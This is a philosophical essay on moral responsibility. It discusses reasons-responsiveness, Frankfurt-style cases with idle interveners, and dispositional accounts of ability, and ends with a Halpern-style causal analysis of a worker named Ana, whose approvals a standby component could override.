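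The mechanism must also be *weakly reactive*, which requires only one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be a moral one.

### Why one reaction is enough

Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. Receptivity is different, because people can understand some kinds of reason and not others. Someone who understands money well, for example, may understand very little about grief. The ability to act on a reason one has recognized seems more like a single power. If a man can get up from his chair to answer the door, it would be strange to say that he lacks the power to get up and help with the dishes just because he doesn't want to.

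The theory depends on this claim because we blame people for ignoring a particular reason that was really there. How they would have responded to some other reason is relevant only if it shows that they had the power to act on the one they ignored.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's main example is a dancer called Matilda. She would not stop waltzing for $100, which we can assume is not a sufficient reason for her, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000 or more. If she heard that her mother had been badly hurt and needed her, she would admit that she ought to go but would keep dancing because she was having too much fun. The table compares her with two other dancers. One recognises only an offer of exactly $1,000 as a reason to stop. The other recognises every reason that Matilda does but cannot stop for anything, like the girl in Hans Christian Andersen's "The Red Shoes".

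| Reason to stop | Matilda | Dancer with a strange pattern | Dancer who cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Sees the reason and stops | Sees the reason and stops | Sees the reason, dances on |
| $1,001 | Sees the reason and stops | Does not see it, dances on | Sees the reason, dances on |
| $5,000 | Sees the reason and stops | Does not see it, dances on | Sees the reason, dances on |
| Her mother needs her | Sees the reason, dances on | Does not see it, dances on | Sees the reason, dances on |
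| **Strongly responsive?** | No | No | No |
| **Weakly responsive?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Moderately responsive?** | Yes | No | No |

Only the moderate standard separates Matilda from both of the others. If she heard about her mother and stayed on the dance floor, she would be responsible for staying, and that seems right.

The definitions also have an awkward consequence. Suppose a fourth dancer recognises every reason that Matilda does but would act on only one of them, an offer of exactly $1,000. She counts as moderately responsive because she is regularly receptive and weakly reactive, even though her pattern of acting on reasons is as strange as the second dancer's pattern of recognising them. Fischer and Ravizza have to say that she could stop for $1,001 but for some reason never would.

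### Making the process one's own

A mechanism can respond well to reasons without being the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza think that people come to own their mechanisms by "taking responsibility" for them, which in their special sense means acquiring a certain view of oneself. Fischer's 2006 paper lists three conditions:

1. The person sees themselves as the source of their behaviour, in the sense that their choices and actions have effects in the world.
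2. The person accepts that they are a fair target of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, for how they exercise this agency in certain contexts.
3. The person bases this view of themselves, in an appropriate way, on the evidence.

People usually meet these conditions gradually, through moral education. They take responsibility for a kind of mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, so they don't have to take responsibility again for each action. Ana, for example, doesn't need to think about these conditions when she opens an invoice.

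If someone secretly installed a perfectly responsive mechanism in a person overnight, the conditions would not make her responsible for whatever it led her to do. When she woke up, she would not have taken responsibility for the new mechanism, so it would not be hers.

In a reply to critics, Fischer and Ravizza say they are after a kind of "self-engagement". An addict who knows his craving is irresistible, and takes the drug because he sees no point in fighting it, is passive toward his own action. A sailor who knows his rudder is broken is in a similar position. Neither thinks his choices make any difference, so neither meets the condition about having effects in the world.

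The condition about reactive attitudes is harder to defend. Alfred Mele imagines Phil, an ordinary responsible adult who meets the philosopher Ted Honderich and becomes convinced that no one, himself included, is a fair target of such attitudes. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, Phil then stops being responsible. Andrew Eshleman objects that people who refuse to see themselves as the source of a harm are often guilty partly because of that refusal. Fischer says he is willing to drop this condition and keep the other two, and accepts that "taking responsibility" would then lose its ordinary meaning. This seems a minor drawback, since people should not be able to escape blame by coming to believe that no one deserves it.

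A thorough enough manipulator might also cause someone to acquire the right view of themselves. In Pereboom's example, a man called Plum commits a murder. In one version manipulators control Plum's brain directly from moment to moment, and in another they only design him at the start of his life. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer uses ownership to explain why Plum is not responsible when the control is direct, but thinks Plum can be responsible when the manipulators only designed him. Pereboom concedes that he had neglected ownership. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks his examples can include it if the manipulators also produce Plum's view of himself. The ownership conditions would then not protect Fischer's theory, and he would have to say that Plum is responsible or find some other fault in how Plum acquired this view.

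### What counts as the same mechanism?

Each test of responsiveness holds the mechanism fixed while the reasons change, so the result depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza decide this by relying on examples and on what seems natural to say about them, and they offer no rule.

Fischer needs a description of the mechanism that is neither too broad nor too narrow, because the description can decide the result of the test. If we describe the mechanism as "Zappa's brain", it is still operating when Garcia manipulates him, so we cannot justify leaving Garcia out of the test. If we describe it as "deliberation during which Hendrix asks for nothing", it cannot operate when Hendrix asks for something, so it cannot respond to him.

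McKenna presses this objection using one of Fischer and Ravizza's own examples. Brown is addicted to Plezu, an invented, extremely pleasant drug. Suppose he would resist it only if he had a very strong reason, which would give him much more energy or focus than usual. Fischer and Ravizza say that a different mechanism would then be at work. McKenna asks why we shouldn't say that Brown has one mechanism, which reacts only to strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza resist this because it would mean that a mechanism can react to some reasons without being able to react to others. But they have given no independent reason for counting two mechanisms.

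Ishtiyaque Haji, who has a similar theory, tries to fill the gap by holding fixed the desire that immediately leads to the action, whatever gives that desire its strength, and the person's scheme of values. A severe addict's desire has such a powerful base that it counts as a different source of action from an ordinary person's. As the Encyclopedia points out, Fischer and Ravizza could simply adopt this account. McKenna has sketched another approach, based on how morally competent people interpret one another's actions as showing good or ill will.

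The lack of a rule for telling mechanisms apart matters little when an override stays idle, because any sensible rule would distinguish Zappa's deliberation from a demon's manipulation, or Ana's thinking from the component's redirection of it. The problem is much more serious for addiction and compulsion, and it would also be serious if a machine were part of the decision process.

### People whom only extreme reasons would move

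Mele's second character, Fred, has agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, though he would leave if there were a raging fire. That is enough to make his mechanism weakly reactive. If a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, Fred can react to any reason he recognises. The theory therefore implies that he is responsible for staying at home, which seems harsh.

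Fischer and Ravizza could have treated Fred as they treated Brown, by saying that the fire would give him a burst of energy and bring a different mechanism into play. But that would depend on the distinction McKenna says they cannot justify. In 2006 Fischer instead accepted that Fred counts as responsible on their theory, because his compulsion is strong but not literally irresistible. He pointed out that being responsible is not the same as being blameworthy, and called the whole subject "messy around the edges".

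Fischer was also willing to follow Mele's advice and strengthen the requirement. He suggests that there may be "spheres of responsiveness", with the outer ones too remote to show that someone is responsible. A raging fire would presumably lie in an outer sphere, but he does not say where the borders are. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* instead proposes handling the same case by distinguishing weakly sufficient reasons from strongly sufficient ones.

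Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, propose a better approach, which is to let responsibility come in degrees. They compare two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is suffering from depression and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film he had seen many times. Both knew they ought to come, and both would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars. Both therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard, yet Thomas seems much more to blame.

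Coates and Swenson explain the difference by how much would have to be different for the person to act on a sufficient reason. The more that would have to be different, the less responsible the person is. Thomas might have come if the film had been slightly duller, but Marcia would have come only if something more drastic had been different. They treat receptivity in the same way, and say that young adolescents are less responsible than adults partly because they recognize reasons in a less intelligible pattern.

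This deals with Fred reasonably well, since he would be responsible to only a very small degree. Someone who thinks he is not responsible at all will still want a minimum level of reactivity for responsibility, and Coates and Swenson take no firm position on where it should be. But it is easier to believe that Fred is barely responsible than that he is as responsible as Thomas.

### Reasons the agent ignored

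McKenna and Paul Russell noticed that the evidence for reactivity can, oddly, come from how a person would respond to a different reason from the one we blame her for ignoring. Suppose that determinism is true and that Matilda, told of her mother's accident, goes on dancing. We blame her for ignoring her mother, but in the closest possible world where she has that very same reason to stop, she ignores it too. Our evidence that her mechanism is reactive, and so that she could have responded to her mother's need, is that she would have stopped for $1,000.

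Fischer and Ravizza can reply that what matters is a general power, and the bribe is only evidence of it. This reply works if being able to react to one reason to act differently means being able to react to any such reason. Many critics doubt that it does, and cases like Brown's and Fred's give reason for doubt.

McKenna suggests a different reply, close to one of Haji's, that keeps the reason the same and varies the agent's background beliefs. Perhaps Matilda would have left the dance if she had thought that nobody else could get to the hospital. Leaving then would be a response to her mother's need, so it would be far better evidence than her response to a bribe. McKenna also thinks that Fischer and Ravizza should require the agent to react in more than one scenario, while still setting a weaker requirement for reactivity than for receptivity. That would exclude the dancer who acts only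 on an offer of exactly $1,000. McKenna credits Mele with observing that it will be hard to say how much weaker the requirement should be.

These changes would improve the theory without altering its basic structure. Fischer should probably give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, and Todd and Tognazzini report that he has argued the theory's fundamentals would survive without it.

### Reasons the agent could not see

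Todd and Tognazzini's own objection is about receptivity. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes refrains for that reason. But inexplicably, he cannot see that *your* pain is a reason not to slap you. He would not recognise this reason in any possible scenario where his actual mechanism operates. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

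The theory implies that Tony is responsible for slapping you if his pattern of recognition is understandable. If it isn't, his mechanism is not regularly receptive, so he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he knows that her pain is a reason not to slap her. Todd and Tognazzini think both results are wrong.

They consider three repairs. One is to say that receptivity, too, is all of a piece, so that anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise them all. This is hard to believe, because people seem to have blind spots. Another is to say that this holds only within each type of reason. That has some appeal. If a friend admits that he wronged Jim by breaking a promise but says he cannot see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we assume that he is being stubborn. But the problem returns if Tony recognises every type of reason except pain, and slaps someone when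 pain is the only reason not to.

Their preferred repair also requires the mechanism to be receptive to the actual reason. There must be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present and the agent recognises it. Tony meets this requirement when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you, so both verdicts are right.

The addition is sensible and fits the theory's emphasis on what actually happened. However, people who are callous enough may be unable to see that certain victims matter, and the new requirement would excuse them. Todd and Tognazzini try to avoid this by stipulating that Tony acts from no morally reprehensible reason, but the requirement does not restrict motives. A racist who cannot see that a particular group's suffering is a reason for anything would fail to meet it, just as Tony does.

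The paper on autism raises a different difficulty about recognising reasons, arguing that some autistic people may meet all of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and yet not be responsible for a range of actions. In one study it cites, Peterson and Bowler (2000) asked autistic children how things would have been if some event had not happened. They also gave the children a false-belief test, which involved working out where a puppet would look for a ball that another puppet had moved. Of the autistic participants who answered the first kind of question correctly, 44 percent passed the false-belief test, compared with 76 percent in the control group. A later study found that autistic children did better when the story stated the character's false belief outright. The paper concludes that autistic people reason well about imagined situations described to them, but have trouble coming up with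 such situations unprompted.

The imaginary interview spells everything out, so someone could do well in it and still miss a reason in real life because nobody had pointed it out. This gap in the test applies to anyone who is tired or distracted, as well as to autistic people. The evidence for the claim about autistic people's responsibility is much weaker. Puppet tasks are very different from adult moral decisions, and the paper reports that autistic people distinguish moral rules from conventions at least as well as others do.

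### Doing without mechanisms

Carl Ginet has suggested that Fischer go back to talking about the person instead of mechanisms, and consider "the agent as he actually was". In the actual sequence, Zappa had all his usual dispositions, because Garcia did not interfere with him. If we hold those dispositions fixed, and ignore the ones he would have had under Garcia's influence, then Zappa himself is responsive to reasons.

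Fischer calls this a very nice suggestion but doubts that it avoids the problem. We would still have to say which changes leave the agent as he actually was, and that may be as hard as saying when the mechanism is the same. He is probably right, but Ginet's version has the advantage of matching how we blame people. When Thomas stays at home, we resent him rather than his practical reasoning.

McKenna defended an agent-based theory in 2013, and so have David Brink and Dana Nelkin. Brink and Nelkin think that wrongdoers are blameworthy only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. They think this requires that the person can recognise reasons and act on them, and that the situation allows the person to use that competence. They see no good reason to set a lower standard for reactivity than for receptivity, so they would not have Fischer and Ravizza's trouble with Fred. But a standby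 device seems to take away the kind of opportunity they care about, so they have more to explain about Frankfurt-style cases than Fischer does.

Carolina Sartorio keeps Fischer's focus on the actual sequence but drops the mechanisms. In *Replies to Critics* (2018), she argues that Fischer and Ravizza are not faithful enough to Frankfurt. Frankfurt taught that freedom depends only on what actually explains an action, but they let it depend on what would happen in other scenarios, even when this contributes nothing to the actual explanation.

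Sartorio says that the actual causes of an action include something we usually don't notice, the absence of reasons to do something else. A person who is sensitive to reasons acts because of many such absences. Her example is Ann, a careful driver on an empty road, who is responding both to the road ahead and to the fact that no fire engine is coming. Ann keeps driving partly because none is coming, which is a claim about why she actually drives on and not only about what she would do if one came. In the same way, Zappa plays the banjo partly because Hendrix has not asked for the guitar, and Ana approved the invoice partly because nothing suggested that the roof was unfinished.

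This is an attractive way to explain why Garcia is irrelevant, but some philosophers, including Carlos Moya, deny that absences can cause anything. On their view, the lack of a sprinkler may help explain a fire, but only something like an electrical fault caused it. Sartorio answers that her theory can use a substitute such as Phil Dowe's "quasi-causation". Roughly, the lack of a sprinkler quasi-caused the fire if the fault caused it and, in the closest possible worlds with a sprinkler, the sprinkler prevents the fire.

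An unused override makes this substitute harder to apply. In the closest world in which Hendrix asks for the guitar, Zappa still plays the banjo, because Garcia makes him. Sartorio could say that the request would have stopped the process that actually led to the playing, though another would have replaced it. But then she too would seem to need an account of when two processes count as the same.

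Moya also doubts that causes are the most basic part of the explanation. Suppose Carlos steals a library book but would not have done so if he had believed that the theft would ruin his family. Sartorio says that the absence of this belief is among the causes of the theft. Moya thinks that Carlos's capacities for deliberation and practical reasoning explain both why the absence mattered and what he would have done if he had held the belief. Sartorio replies that, on her view, capacities may underlie the causal facts, as long as they make Carlos free by way of those facts.

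## Does a device that never acts change what a person is able to do?

Critics who point to flickers of freedom say that Black leaves Jones some small alternative. Other philosophers go further and argue that Jones keeps the full ability to decide differently, because Black never does anything to him. If they are right, Jones is responsible and could have done otherwise, so his case is not a counterexample to PAP.

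These philosophers are compatibilists, but unlike Fischer they want to show that people in a deterministic world can have regulative control. They base their argument on what it is for a glass to be fragile.

### Masks and finks

Earlier compatibilists were wrong to hold that a person is able to do something whenever they would do it if they chose to. Determinism doesn't threaten ability in this sense, because someone who was bound to choose as they did might still have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a dog with blond hair. Her father offers her a blond puppy or a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, but she wasn't able to pick it up, because she couldn't want to.

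Philosophers once explained fragility in the same way, by saying that a glass is fragile if it would break if struck. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) explains why this fails too. Someone might pack a fragile glass so well that it would survive a blow. The glass is still fragile, but the packing is a *mask*, which stops a disposition from showing. A *fink* removes the disposition at the moment it would have shown. For example, a live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when touched, but it may have a safety device that would cut the current as soon as anyone touched it. *Finking Frankfurt* (Cohen and Handfield, 2007) retells David Lewis's example of a sorcerer who wants to protect a glass. If anything struck it, he would instantly change its molecular structure so that it was no longer fragile. As long as nothing strikes the glass, it seems natural to call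 it fragile, even though it would not break if struck.

The opposite can also happen. A dead wire is still dead if it has a device that would turn it on when someone touched it, and a concrete block is still sturdy if it is wired to explosives that would go off when someone hit it. We therefore can't reliably tell what a thing is like now from what would happen to it if someone touched or hit it.

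### The ability that Jones keeps

Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, known as the new dispositionalists, think that abilities are dispositions or bundles of dispositions. Fara holds that a person is able to do something if they are disposed to do it when they try. The new dispositionalists argue that Jones can still decide against Black's wishes, just as the packed glass is still fragile.

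Cohen and Handfield set out Smith's version with characters from *Hamlet*. Claudius wants Laertes to stab Hamlet, and has implanted a device in Laertes' brain that he will activate if Laertes seems about to change his mind. Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord. Smith thinks that responsibility requires two capacities, one for reaching correct beliefs about what is worth doing and one for acting on those beliefs. To find out whether Laertes has them, Smith looks at the relevant features of his brain and ignores whatever lies outside them, provided it isn't interfering. Claudius is like the sorcerer. He would take away Laertes' capacity to hold back only if Laertes were about to use it, so until then Laertes has it. (Claudius is a fink if his device would remove the capacity and a mask if it would only block it. Cohen and Handfield think nothing important depends on which.)

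Fischer also sets the demon aside when he tests whether Zappa's deliberation responds to reasons. But as the Encyclopedia notes, he and Ravizza do not think this lets them conclude that Zappa was free to stop playing. That seems right, because whether Zappa could have stopped playing in that studio depends partly on the demon.

### Ability and opportunity

The word "able" has two senses here. Pete Sampras is able to play tennis, but he is not able to play now if he has no racket. Philosophers often call the first kind of ability general, meaning what someone can do across a wide range of circumstances, and the second specific, meaning what they can do in the situation they are in. In *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, Cyr discusses John Maier's example of Rachel, who has the general ability to speak Mandarin but not the opportunity to use it, because a dose of novocaine temporarily prevents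 her from speaking it.

Randolph Clarke argues that the new dispositionalism is at best a plausible account of general abilities, and that free will may require specific abilities. Ann Whittle independently reached much the same conclusion. Jones in the voting booth has the general ability to choose a Republican, since in most elections nothing would stop him, but with Black's device in his head he has no opportunity to do so.

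In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) imagines Ben, an excellent swimmer. Someone has tied him to a chair, and he watches a child drown in a lake. Ben's general ability to swim is no reason to blame him, because his responsibility depends on whether he can swim while tied up.

A new dispositionalist can reply that the ropes are holding Ben, whereas the device isn't doing anything to Jones. Smith makes this point by calling Black a "standby cause", one that has no effects of its own in the circumstances. Whittle answers that inactive things often affect what we can do. A pacemaker's failure to fire, for example, affects what its owner can do. She also describes an oven with a built-in mechanism that would make it explode if anyone switched it on. Nobody ever does, so the mechanism stays idle, but the oven still can't cook dinner.

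Whittle argues against even a weaker form of PAP, on which responsibility requires only the general ability to do otherwise. She imagines that Black leaves his device in Jones permanently, programmed with every decision he wants Jones to make, and that by an amazing series of coincidences it never has to act. Jones now lacks even the general ability, but Whittle thinks he is still responsible for what he does. She admits that the example is far-fetched, and people who are unsure about it may prefer her other one, in which treatment in a concentration camp has left Olive unable to disobey orders from anyone except Derek. Derek tells her to smash some windows, and she does. She seems responsible because she could have refused him, even though she can't refuse orders in general.

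Olive's case shows that the general ability is not required for blame, and Ben's shows that it is not enough. Defenders of PAP therefore need to show that Jones had both the general ability and an opportunity to choose differently.

### Is the intervener an obstacle?

Vihvelin accepts this challenge. According to Franklin's review of her book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, she distinguishes narrow from wide abilities. Someone has the narrow ability to ride a bicycle if they have the skill and are physically and mentally fit to use it. They have the wide ability if they also have a bicycle available and nothing external prevents them from riding it. Vihvelin claims that Jones has both the narrow and the wide ability to choose differently.

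Vihvelin's argument depends on when the intervener acts. A "Bodyguard" intervenes when the person begins to do the unwanted thing. She says these cases cannot refute PAP, because a person who can begin to do otherwise keeps some ability to do otherwise. A "Preemptor" intervenes earlier, in response to an involuntary sign. For Vihvelin, an obstacle is something that would make a person fail if they tried. A Preemptor never makes anyone fail, because it acts before they can try. In every possible scenario where Jones tries to choose Bush, the Preemptor is absent. She concludes that it is not an obstacle and that Jones has the wide ability to choose Bush.

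Franklin objects that anything making it impossible even to try seems to be an obstacle "par excellence", and he finds no defence of the opposite view in the book. Vihvelin's definition also implies that a device that blocked a choice halfway through would be an obstacle to that choice, but would stop being one if an engineer made it act a second sooner. It is hard to believe that this change would make the person any freer.

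Fara's account has a related problem with people who are unable to try. Suppose Betty is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm she would succeed, since she could try only if she were not in a coma. To avoid saying that she is able to raise it, Fara holds that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it cannot be in. He gives the example of a rubber ball nailed to a wall, which he says is not disposed to bounce when dropped. Clarke objected that, by this reasoning, salt would stop being soluble if someone sealed it in an unbreakable container. The principle also seems to count against Fara's own defence of PAP. The device in the voting booth would act before Jones could try to choose Bush, so it seems that Jones, like the ball, would lack the relevant disposition, which is to choose Bush if he tries.

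Vetter and Jaster identify the underlying difficulty with comparing Jones to a fragile glass. A glass can be fragile even if nothing can ever reach it to strike it, because fragility requires only the right internal structure. But in at least one important sense of "ability", a person is able to act only if they can initiate the action, and an early intervener takes away Jones's power to do that.

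### Standby helpers

All the devices discussed so far would have prevented something. Neil Levy asked in 2008 what we should say about an idle device that would have helped. Cova reproduces Levy's main example in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*.

Jillian is walking along a beach when she sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a phobia of deep water, and if she tried to reach the child, panic would overcome her. She knows about the phobia but underestimates it and thinks she could save the child. A kindly neurosurgeon has secretly given her a chip that monitors her brain. If she decided to save the child, he would use it to dampen her fear, and she would succeed. She decides not to try, and the child drowns.

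Jillian seems responsible for the child's death. Without the chip, she would deserve blame for not trying, but not for the death, because she could not have prevented it. Levy concludes that the chip gives her a capacity even though it never acts. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* calls such a helper a Frankfurt enabler.

Levy uses the enabler to set a dilemma for Frankfurt's supporters:

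- If an idle helper can give Jillian a capacity, an idle overrider may be able to take one away from Jones. We are then not entitled to assume that Jones keeps the capacities that responsibility requires.
- If idle devices make no difference to capacities, we have to explain why the chip seems to make Jillian responsible for the child's death.

Levy sees no principled reason to count the helpers and ignore the overriders. He thinks people want to ignore Black because they mistakenly assume that a mind depends only on what is inside the person. Levy and the new dispositionalists both defend PAP, but the new dispositionalists say that Jones is responsible and could have done otherwise, while Levy says that we cannot be confident Jones is responsible at all.

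In 2011 Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna replied that a person gains or loses a capacity only when the device intervenes. On this view, Jillian would have acquired the capacity to save the child only once the neurosurgeon began to calm her. Levy answered in 2012 that capacities are dispositions, and that inactive features of a person's surroundings can partly constitute a capacity.

The dead wire example supports Haji and McKenna's view of what Jillian is like now. The wire is dead even if it would become live if touched, and Jillian is still phobic even if the neurosurgeon would calm her. But she could still have saved the child. Cova explains how both things can be true by distinguishing abilities from possibilities. If Jillian had no chip but was carrying a potion that would suppress her phobia, she would not have the ability to save the child until she drank it, but saving the child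 would already be possible for her. On this account, Jillian fails to try to save the child whether or not she has the chip, but she fails to save the child only if she has it.

Cova uses this to resist Levy's conclusion about Jones. Black removes the possibility of doing otherwise, but Frankfurt's supporters said so from the start. To lose his responsibility, Jones would have to lose something more basic, such as the capacity to respond to reasons, and Jillian's story does not show that an idle device can give or remove that capacity. She already responds to reasons well in everyday life, so at most the chip would stop panic from masking her capacity to do so. According to Cova, Clarke has objected on similar grounds that Levy's lesson about omissions does not apply to actions like Jones's.

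Vihvelin's view has more trouble with helpers who never act. In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Yishai Cohen imagines Julie at the edge of a cliff, with an injured camper on another cliff across a gap too wide to jump. Determinism is true, and Black, who is hundreds of miles away, can detect an involuntary sign in Julie's brain that she is about to decide to step towards the camper. If he detected the sign, he would press a button to make a bridge appear in time for her to cross. Julie knows all this, but she leaves because she doesn't want to be late for a concert.

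If, as Vihvelin holds, determinism leaves people's options intact, Julie clearly could have helped, but only because Black would have responded to the sign. If we take his response into account in Julie's case, we have to do the same for Jones, and then Jones could not have chosen Bush. Yishai Cohen offers a second version to answer the objection that idle devices can add options but never remove them. In this version, the bridge is already there but Black would remove it if the sign appeared, so Julie cannot help the camper.

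The simplest explanation of all these cases is that idle devices can add or remove opportunities but don't change the person's own abilities. This explanation treats helpers and overriders alike, as Levy demands, but it supports his doubts about Jones only if responsibility requires an opportunity to do otherwise, which is the point in dispute.

### If Levy is right anyway

Cova also argues that PAP fails even if an idle device can remove a capacity. Frankfurt compared Jones with how he would have been without Black, and Levy objects to the assumption that Black makes no difference. But we can consider Jones with Black standing by, without making that comparison. If Jones seems responsible, as he did to most of the people Cova surveyed, and he could not have done otherwise, PAP is false. If Black's presence has removed some capacity, that only shows that responsibility doesn't require that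 capacity.

If Levy replied that we should not trust our judgements about such strange stories, he would also cast doubt on his own argument, which relies on our judgement about Jillian's equally strange story. In the subtitle of his 2014 reply, *Countering Cova*, he maintains that Frankfurt-style cases are "still broken".

The direct argument avoids Levy's objection, but it appeals to intuition, and PAP also strikes many people as obvious, so the argument only sets one intuition against another. Cova recognises this and falls back on Frankfurt's explanation of why PAP seems true, which is that we hear "I couldn't have done otherwise" as "I did it only because I had to". With that explanation added, Frankfurt's side has the better case. Levy has shown that an idle device can matter, but he has not identified any capacity, other than the ability to do otherwise, that Jones has lost and that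 responsibility requires.

### What if the override is built in?

The sorcerer is not part of the glass, so we can easily set him aside when we ask what the glass is like. But a glass could instead be made of a material that would instantly become very tough if anything struck it. Cohen and Handfield, following Sungho Choi, say that this glass is not fragile. They test this by considering exact duplicates of the glass under the same laws of nature. An ordinary glass protected by a sorcerer has duplicates with no sorcerer nearby, and these are obviously fragile. Every duplicate of the self-toughening glass has the same protection, so none is obviously fragile. They conjecture that nothing can have both a disposition and a built-in fink or mask for it, because the built-in feature would destroy the disposition.

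Lewis seems to have disagreed, and suggested that a glass could be both fragile and not fragile, as long as one of the two dispositions was finkish. But it would be strange to pack the self-toughening glass in straw, so Choi's description seems more natural.

If the conjecture is right, Smith's defence of PAP works at best for external overrides. Cohen and Handfield's counterexample is the willing addict, a character from a 1971 paper by Frankfurt. In their version, she has a craving that would force her to take a drug if she went without it for long enough. She never goes that long, because she chooses to take it regularly, and she may not know that she is addicted. The craving is an idle override, but it is part of her, so by the duplicate test she lacks the ability to abstain. Yet she seems just as responsible for taking the drug as Laertes is for the stabbing.

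Smith might say that the willing addict is responsible only because she once chose to start taking the drug. Cohen and Handfield reply that even if she had been born addicted, her own decision to take the drug would still seem enough to make her responsible. Smith might instead say that the addiction is not really part of her, so she keeps the ability to abstain. But then an unwilling addict, who fights the same craving and loses, must also have that ability, which makes it hard to explain why we excuse him.

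But something can be inside the body without being built in. Cohen and Handfield themselves count Laertes' device as external, although it is in his brain. Vetter and Jaster make a similar point about a drunk person who can't do a handstand. The alcohol is inside the person but outside the mechanism responsible for handstands, so it only masks the general ability.

Permanence also matters. Fara says that a barrel nailed to the floor of a restaurant is no longer disposed to roll, because being nailed down has become "a way of life" for it. Whittle thinks the barrel itself is still disposed to roll, like other barrels and unlike bricks, but the barrel together with its nails is not.

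### What Ana was able to do

Ana's standby component resembles the nails, since it is always there. Ana and the component together cannot refuse a payment, but Ana considered apart from it knows how to check an invoice against an order and turn down a bad one. If a surgeon removed the component, she could refuse payments without learning anything new. The same operation would not give that ability to someone who had never understood invoices.

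It therefore makes sense to say that Ana has kept her ability to refuse but lost the opportunity to use it. This would be harder to defend if the component did part of her everyday reasoning, because removing it might then remove some of her skill. But as long as it only monitors her, it is not part of how she decides.

Ana still lacks regulative control. A new dispositionalist would say that she could have refused the roofers' bill, but that is true only in the sense that she had the skills to refuse it, because refusing was not an option for her that day.

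An idle component could also give Ana an opportunity. Suppose she freezes whenever a supplier shouts at her, but a different component would steady her if she decided to challenge a bill. If she lets a bill through without deciding to challenge it, the component does nothing, but she could have challenged it.

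## Which part is in control when a machine could redirect a person but does not?

Ana's standby component does not affect her skills, but it takes away her opportunity to refuse. If she will end up approving every invoice whatever she thinks of it, why not say that the component controls the payments and that her approval is only a formality?

Let V be the verdict that Ana's own deliberation reaches, or would reach if nothing disturbed it. Let G be the outcome that the designers set the component to secure, and let A be what Ana finally does. Each of these can be "approve" or "refuse". The component redirects Ana when it is switched on and V differs from G. If it redirects her, A equals G. Otherwise, A equals V.

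With a perfect override, A equals G whatever V is. But V and G agreed about the roofers' invoice, so A equalled both, and someone who saw only the approval could not tell whether it depended on V or G. We can try to find out by changing one part of the story at a time.

| Change to the story | Ana's verdict (V) | Component's aim (G) | Does it redirect her? | What she does (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
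| None | Approve | Approve | No | Approve |
| Ana's verdict changes | Refuse | Approve | Yes | Approve |
| A surgeon removes the component | Approve | None | No | Approve |
| A surgeon removes it and her verdict changes | Refuse | None | No | Refuse |
| The component's aim reverses | Approve | Refuse | Yes | Refuse |

With the component in place, changing Ana's verdict doesn't change what she does, which suggests that she isn't in control. If the component is removed, what she does follows her verdict, which suggests that she is. Reversing the component's aim reverses the result, which suggests that the component is in control. These results are all correct, but they describe what would have happened in other circumstances, and we already knew that Ana lacked regulative control. To find out whether she guided this approval, we need to know what caused it.

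### What caused the approval?

Under the usual legal test, something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. Halpern, a computer scientist, explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) why this test isn't always enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though it obviously broke the bottle.

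Halpern describes a situation by a set of variables, with equations that state how each depends on the others. Roughly, a fact is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The fact and the outcome both occurred.
2. We can hold some of the other variables (or none) at the values they actually had, change the fact, and find that the outcome no longer occurs.
3. The fact includes nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause of it.

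Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it would not save the bottle, whichever other facts we hold at their actual values. Earlier versions of the definition also let us suppose that Billy never threw. The 2015 version lets us hold things fixed only as they actually were, which brings it close to Fischer's idea of the actual sequence.

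Ana's verdict is like Suzy's throw. If we hold fixed the fact that the component did not redirect her, and change her verdict to "refuse", she refuses, so her verdict is a cause of the approval. The component's being on is like Billy's throw. If we switch it off, Ana still approves the invoice, whatever else we hold fixed, so its being on is not a cause.

The component's aim (G) is a cause of Ana's approval, although its being switched on is not. If the component had aimed at refusal, it would have redirected Ana and she would have refused. We don't need to hold anything fixed to get this result, so G is a but-for cause, and but-for causes count as causes on every version of the definition. The aim differs from being switched on because a component that was off would have left Ana's approval alone, whereas one with the opposite aim would have blocked it.

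These results depend on which variables we include. Suppose we leave out the variable that records whether the component redirected Ana. Neither changing her verdict nor switching the component off then makes a difference by itself, but doing both does. On this cruder model, the two facts therefore form a cause together, and each is only what Halpern calls "part of a cause". He reaches the same result about a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee when the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The antidote and the absence of poison together caused the victim to survive, but the antidote alone did not.

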